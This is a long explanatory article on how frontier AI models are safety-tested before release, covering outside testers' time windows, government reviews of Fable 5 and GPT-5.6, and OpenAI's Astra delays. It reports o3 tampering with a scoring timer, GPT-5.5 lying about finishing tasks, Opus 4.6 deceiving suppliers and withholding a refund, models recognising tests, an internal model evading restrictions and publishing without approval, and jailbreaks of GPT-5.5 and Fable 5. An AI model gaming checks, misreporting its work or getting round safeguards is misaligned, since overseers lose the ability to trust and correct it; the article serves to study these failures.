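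The model also changed after May 2024. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so Raine was probably using a different version in April 2025 from the one that passed the launch tests. The sycophantic update could not have contributed to his death, since it came out two weeks later. The link to the launch week is weaker still for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose family joined the litigation in October 2026, because he died almost two years after the launch.

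The deadline could still have done harm indirectly. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health problems. OpenAI's earlier rule was to refuse requests for content about self-harm. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the rush left OpenAI too little time to notice that its new instructions conflicted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the model had "a contradictory rule to keep it going, but don't enable and encourage self-harm". If he is right, the rush mattered because it affected the rules OpenAI wrote for the model, which a longer search for hacking skills would not have changed.

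Time may not have been the main obstacle. During early testing, some people spoke to GPT-4o as if they were growing attached to it, with phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI reported this in August 2024, said the examples appeared benign and promised to study emotional reliance further. In May 2025 it acknowledged that this research had not become part of its launch process. By then, OpenAI had had almost a year after the May 2024 launch to turn the warning into a test without the pressure of that deadline.

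## How many days outside testers get, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's own staff ran the rushed week of tests on GPT-4o. Outside testers depend on the developer even more, because they cannot start until it gives them a model. Some testers of GPT-4 reportedly had six months. Since late 2024, the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed have ranged from three working days to about three weeks.

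### What developers and testers have disclosed

miclchen has listed the periods of outside testing mentioned in system cards and in METR's reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. The table below relies on the system cards themselves for o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and on miclchen's quotations for the rest. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. SecureBio is a non-profit research group that works on biological risks.

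| Model and release | Tester | Calendar time | Weekdays | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022 | – | Early checkpoints |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – | – |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – | Earlier checkpoints |
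| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August | 17 | Early checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September | 5 at most | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | – | 3 | Early snapshot |
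| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January | – | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the release |

A dash marks a detail missing from these sources. The weekday counts are calculated from the dates, except for the three working days for Opus 4.6, which the UK institute reported.

Counting weekends can make a testing window look longer than it was. Apollo, for example, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday. Of the dated windows here, METR's 17 weekdays on GPT-5 come closest to the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. Testers may also have access for longer than they spend testing. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, but Charnock and colleagues put the evaluation time at less than a week. Anthropic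 described that arrangement as "fairly short notice".

A developer also needs time to act on what the testers find. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before it came out. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release, which left OpenAI much more time to respond.

These cases may not be typical. miclchen could list only models with a published figure, and many others went through outside tests of unknown length. Contracts may keep other figures private. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers, which make the terms confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before a tester publishes. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. The disclosed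 cases could be skewed in either direction, since companies have a reason to publicise long windows and testers have a reason to mention short ones.

Testing windows can also differ a lot between testers. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent "several weeks" on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week each to test Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

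### o3 and the complaint about "days"

On 11 April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and money it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week, and one current tester called this "reckless". The *Financial Times*'s sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors.

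The same report said GPT-4's testers had six months. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a person familiar with those tests said testers found dangerous capabilities two months in. Every later testing period in the table is shorter than two months.

That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because GPT-4's testers were exploring a new kind of model and had to work out what to look for. Once a dangerous ability is known, a developer can write a test for it and run that test on the next model in much less time. OpenAI similarly defended itself by pointing to the efficiency of automated testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The article also reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance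 between speed and thoroughness.

Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI made the argument more fully in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated evaluations that could "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measured the right things.

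METR's work on o3 shows why those deep dives matter. When asked to make a piece of software run faster on a graphics processor, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. A fully automatic test that relied on that timer would have counted this as an excellent result. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that METR found cheating attempts in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts and scored the successful cheating attempts as zero.

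METR also had more than "days" for its work. OpenAI wrote that the work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". The two figures may describe the same period, because three weeks contain 15 working days. So the complaint was probably true of some testers, including OpenAI's own staff, but not all.

The *Financial Times* had two other criticisms, both about what the testers had to work with. OpenAI had promised to build specialised versions of its models to test how much they could help with misuse, such as making a biological weapon. This requires custom data, further training (known as fine-tuning) and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

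The o3 system card describes a "helpful-only" version of the model, which OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests. Testing this version reveals more than testing a model that refuses. On questions about creating a biological threat, the versions OpenAI was considering for launch refused every operational planning step, whereas the helpful-only version scored above 20% at every stage of the process. Also training it on specialist biology might raise its ability further. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what o3 could do. It rated o3 below its "High" threshold for biological risk but said several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, so a modest underestimate could have changed the rating.

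The second criticism was that testers worked on checkpoints that OpenAI later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. With o3, METR tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI then ran a last round of automated tests on the launch candidates. Those tests would probably have caught a large jump in ability in the subjects they covered, but they would have been less useful for spotting a new way of cheating.

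### Claude Opus 4.6: three days and an unfinished assessment

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, which the institute tested over three working days. The institute focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and it found no sabotage. It later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the released model, which partly addresses the concern that an early version may behave differently.

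The institute was careful not to claim too much from three days of testing. It had tried a limited number of scenarios, and only looked for sabotage of safety research. It might also have missed a model that sabotages such work extremely rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

A further difficulty was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of its two predecessors. But when the institute showed it a test and a real conversation and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when a model can recognise the test without mentioning it.

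Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, meaning no seriously harmful behaviour that went against what the developers wanted. But the model's outputs often described the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

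The model often talked about tests in Apollo's scenarios but seldom in the UK institute's, probably because some scenarios looked more artificial than others. With a few more weeks, the two groups could have checked this by trying each other's scenarios.

Apollo made a good decision. If it had reported only that it had seen nothing egregious, many readers would have taken that as a pass. Anthropic also deserves credit for printing Apollo's statement and for writing that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results". Anthropic still released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo's first access.

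Waiting for Apollo might not have shown whether the model would deliberately undermine its developer. Apollo did not say how long its experiments would take, and the model might still have recognized better tests as tests. Anthropic also had extensive internal evidence, including automated audits and studies of the model's inner workings, and it said the UK institute's findings largely agreed with its own. But outside testers are useful partly because they don't share the developer's blind spots or its interest in the launch. The outside evidence on this question came largely from three days of work on one kind of sabotage.

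After Opus 4.6 was released, METR examined Anthropic's wider argument that the model was very unlikely to be hiding dangerous goals. Anthropic had cited external testing as one of its grounds. METR published its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* in March 2026, when the public had been using the model for about a month.

### GPT-5.5: a quick discovery and an unchecked repair

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026 even though it was unusually good at hacking. The UK institute had tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had not completed it. The institute noted that the simulation had no active defenders and only weak security.

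OpenAI relied on safeguards to make such a model acceptable for general use. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users, and only people OpenAI had vetted could get more help.

The institute tested these safeguards as well as the model's abilities. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to ignore its restrictions across many requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

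OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI released the model without that check. The company said its own testing campaigns with outside experts had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking.

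In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. He accepts that the repaired safeguards may be strong and that OpenAI can monitor and ban users. But he complains that the institute could neither verify the repair nor require OpenAI to act on its findings. More testing days would fix only the verification problem.

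The test led OpenAI to strengthen the release's safeguards. But blocking jailbreaks that testers have already confirmed is easier than resisting new ones, and the institute's experts took only six hours to find a jailbreak.

Finding a weakness is usually quicker than showing that it has been fixed. Suppose that testers have the same chance of success in every hour of work, and that the original safeguard takes six hours to break on average. If the repair achieved nothing, they would still have a 37% chance of failing to break the repaired version in six hours, and a 5% chance of failing in 18 hours. To rule out, with the same confidence, a safeguard that takes 60 hours to break on average, they would need 180 hours without success.

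These numbers are only illustrative, because a single discovery is weak evidence about the average. They suggest that once someone had fixed the configuration, a small team could have checked in a few days whether the repair had obviously failed. That would have been a short delay for a safeguard on which the case for public release depended. Showing convincingly that the repair was strong would have taken much longer.

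Other outside testers had more complete access to GPT-5.5. CAISI and the UK institute both tested a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with fewer refusals. Apollo tested a representative checkpoint and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models. But it found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of cases, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model, because the two checkpoints it had tested were slightly different.

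### What testers cannot do in a week

A week is enough to run existing tests, and expert attackers can find a serious weakness in an afternoon, but it is harder to establish the most that a model can do. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated. However, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the software that let the models use tools had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR ran out of time before fixing them, so a low score could have come from the models or from the test setup.

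A limited computing budget can have the same effect. The UK institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each simulated network attack. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better than the institute's results suggest.

Long tasks also make it harder to repeat a test many times. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The highest recorded result on the same simulation was three successes in ten, and a tester would need many more attempts to tell whether that model was better than one that succeeded once.

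Someone also has to read what the model did, because its score may not reveal bad behavior. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran Opus 4.6 through a simulated year of managing a vending machine business. The test was mainly meant to measure ability, and Opus 4.6 got the best result so far. But the records showed that it had colluded on prices and lied to suppliers. It also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send the money because "every dollar counts". Anthropic thought the instructions may have encouraged this behavior, since the model was told that only its final bank balance would count.

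AI models can do some of this reading, but a person still has to decide whether strange behaviour is a danger, a fault in the test or a reasonable response to odd instructions. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, testers may also need to see a model's internal reasoning to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming, because its answers might not reveal this. By November 2025, OpenAI was giving several outside groups access to such reasoning.

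Better access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers only send requests and read the answers, from grey-box and white-box access, which let them see part or all of what happens inside the model. For example, a tester with black-box access can estimate how often a model would give a dangerous short answer by asking it a thousand times and counting. With grey-box access, the tester may be able to read the probabilities the model assigns to its next words and get a more precise estimate from far fewer attempts.

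The paper cautions that testers need time to use deeper access. If a company hands over a lot of technical information for a one-week test, the testers may not have time to read it. Deeper access also makes it easier for the company's secrets to leak. And reading probabilities would have done little to help the UK institute check whether OpenAI had repaired its safeguards, because that required attacking the finished system.

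### Shrinking or just short?

The disclosed windows don't fit the steady decline suggested by the *Financial Times* comparison, from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. The best comparison is between different models tested by the same organisation. METR had six days with o1-preview, about a week each with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and then about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its windows grew longer for most of 2025, including around the time of the newspaper's report.

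The UK institute's time to test Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days and then to three working days. With only three cases, these changes could easily be due to chance.

Outside testers probably did get less time with the models of late 2024 than with GPT-4, but how much less is uncertain. The six months seems to describe GPT-4's testing as a whole, while METR's week with GPT-4.5 was one organisation's share of the testing. Outside red-teamers had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. That is a fairer comparison with GPT-4, and it shows a much smaller drop.

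Developers also release models more often now. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, so testing each for six months would have left finished models waiting. When a new model is only a modest improvement, testers can reuse their equipment and concentrate on what has changed. A week of testing may therefore be more useful for the fifth model in a series than for the first.

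That argument is weaker when the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, as with GPT-5.5 and the simulated network attack. The tasks are also getting longer. In April 2025, METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. A year later, the UK institute was testing GPT-5.5 on a task that would take an expert 20 hours. Each attempt at such a task uses more computing and leaves a longer record to read. Even if windows have stayed at a week or two, testers can probably examine a smaller share of what the newest models can do.

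## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: government review after and before release

The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards but had no power to hold the model back. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice to control who could use new models. It made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers before releasing it to the public. Both times, officials feared that the models would help attackers break into computer systems.

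### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

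Customers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but any company that had built Fable 5 into its software had to find those connections and redirect them to another model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that some tools adopt the latest model automatically. It also warns that a company might need to review its customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations before switching.

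### What the Amazon researchers found

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence.

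Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the code gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might also have worked on harder targets where Fable 5 could do things that weaker models can't. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. It also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion.

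In the letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but this does not establish what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

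In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, US officials, the UK institute, private groups and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, which would mean that officials reversed their decision within three days.

New evidence can be a good reason to withdraw an approval, but Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, so somebody was bound to find a narrow jailbreak eventually. The government and the company had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model should be taken off the market.

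Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a framework for scoring jailbreaks. The framework would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it seems to have needed little more than an ordinary request.

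### Was it an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second allows Commerce to tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Commerce often sends similar letters about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but those usually concern particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered all foreigners worldwide.

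Anthropic was probably not exporting anything, because Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but never the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

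Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the possible reply that a foreign company could ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access would eventually transfer some of the technology. The essay points out that export rules already exempt finished software from the relevant restriction, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

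Kessler said Commerce had not formally consulted other departments and did not have to. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had sent a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what it would take to restore access, and whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and a week later the government lifted it. Because Commerce's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", Anthropic had to switch the models off before anyone could settle the legal argument.

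### A new filter and a list of promises

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

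In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from some users about tighter limits on coding and censored answers to basic biology questions. The directive therefore changed the product, but if Anthropic is right that the Amazon method only unlocked routine defensive work, customers lost some useful functions with almost no gain in safety.

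Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. None of this was needed to block the Amazon method. Some of it continued existing cooperation, and all of it could make the next review earlier and better informed. But Anthropic was negotiating with officials who could keep its best products off the market, so it could not easily refuse.

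### GPT-5.6: approval customer by customer

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Sam Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman told employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

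OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. Several groups tested the model before or during it:

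- OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses, including more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years to do that much work.
- Human testers were to continue for two more weeks after the preview began, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).
- CAISI tested the model for the government. Axios' July *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.
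- SecureBio recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests.
- METR could not measure reliably how long a task the model can complete on its own, because it so often found shortcuts to the answers. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted shortcuts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

It is unclear how long CAISI had to evaluate the model. OpenAI had been showing officials what the model could do since before Anthropic's shutdown, so CAISI may have had more time than the preview period.

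OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). One change may have been to how OpenAI monitors conversations. In the preview, a larger model reviewed a conversation after a classifier flagged it. By July, IT Brief UK reported, OpenAI said its reviewing model no longer relied only on those flags. OpenAI also said that the safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, blocked about ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those on previous models. That figure does not measure how much the government's review added, because it compares Sol with older models rather than with its own preview.

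When the preview began, OpenAI had already committed publicly to the release by publishing prices and promising general availability "in the coming weeks". Altman hoped that would mean a couple of weeks, and it took 13 days. The problems may have been quick to fix, or officials may have asked only for changes that fitted the schedule.

### The cost of stopping before and after release

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
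|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | An order threatening penalties | A request |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody. Mythos 5 returned for about 100 organisations after two weeks | About 20 organisations at first |
| Public wait | Nearly 19 days | 13 days from the start of the preview |
| Known changes | A new classifier, with more false alarms | "Many changes", mostly unspecified |

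The waits were similar in length, but Anthropic's customers had to repair their software on a Friday evening with no warning, while OpenAI's kept using GPT-5.5. The disruption would have been worse if Fable 5 had been available for six months, because more businesses would have depended on it. OpenAI's delay also did harm, but the harm is harder to see because nobody can list the security flaws that defenders would have found with GPT-5.6 in those 13 days.

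A government can also act on a finding that the developer would ignore. In the numerical example at the start, the developer releases a model despite an alarm because it would lose too much by cancelling. Commerce had no customers to lose, so it could stop a model that Anthropic had strong reasons to keep selling. This is useful if the alarm is right, but officials also lose little from a false alarm, so they may act on evidence that is too weak. Anthropic thought they had done so here, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

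### Reasons other than the test results

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June directive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

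The strongest evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had found. But Fable 5 had much stronger hacking abilities behind its safeguards, so a way around them was more worrying. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, though more gently. Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for broad release, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition.

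Officials also had political reasons to release the models. When Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5, he said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reported that Trump had said on 19 June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. If that is accurate, he said so 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls, and any government tester who found a serious flaw in between would have had to contradict him. A review in those conditions can easily become a ratifying assessment, though there is no evidence that CAISI softened a finding.

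Published criteria would help outsiders tell a security decision from a political one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach, which lacked such criteria, "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

### Thirty days, if the company agrees

The administration had already planned for earlier reviews. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. Under the order, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Partners may get a model well before the public does, so a review that follows this wording could start earlier than news reports suggest. Those reports often describe the period as 30 days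 before public release.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer only two days. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency is to identify with a classified test of hacking ability. A model that fed users' delusions, as GPT-4o allegedly did, would not be covered on that ground. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. But after what happened to Fable 5, few companies would feel entirely free to refuse to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

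Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access. Nolan, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model, which would be a rare limit on internal deployment.

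Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then avoid studying an early checkpoint that differs from the final product. But a company with a nearly finished model usually has a launch plan, so it may already be committed to the launch when the review starts.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so review before release matters most for the models the framework excludes. Including them would still have done little about Chinese models, because a voluntary American process depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Axios quotes a source as saying that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means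 for China*, 2026).

Critics with quite different politics disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street feared "de facto licensing" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

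Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported that, as of 9 September, companies still had no clear answer about how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models the framework covered. Officials had not let them scan or photograph the framework in August, so they were working largely from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". The White House said it was still working with companies to implement the framework. By then OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold.

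## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: one delayed and released, one cancelled

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done. Staff use of an unreleased model had earlier shown OpenAI how much its tests could miss.

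### What the tests missed before July

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting staff use it in a limited, monitored way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

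OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion for several weeks.

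METR had asked developers to test models before widespread internal use. OpenAI's tests suited models that work on shorter tasks, so another month of the same testing would probably have found little.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do, so a company should start with limited use and be ready to pause. This approach is sensible if the limited use is well contained, but in one case the model disobeyed its instructions and published a result outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but others had already seen and used the method. The result was harmless, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back. The public learned of the pause only after it was over.

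### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI got its first strong evidence about Astra's hacking ability from a few days of internal tests in early August. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and it published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, had reached only "High", the level below.

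A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but it acted as though the model might. This was a good way to handle an unfinished assessment, because waiting for certainty would have meant working on a possibly dangerous model for weeks under the old security rules.

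OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and tests. It promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

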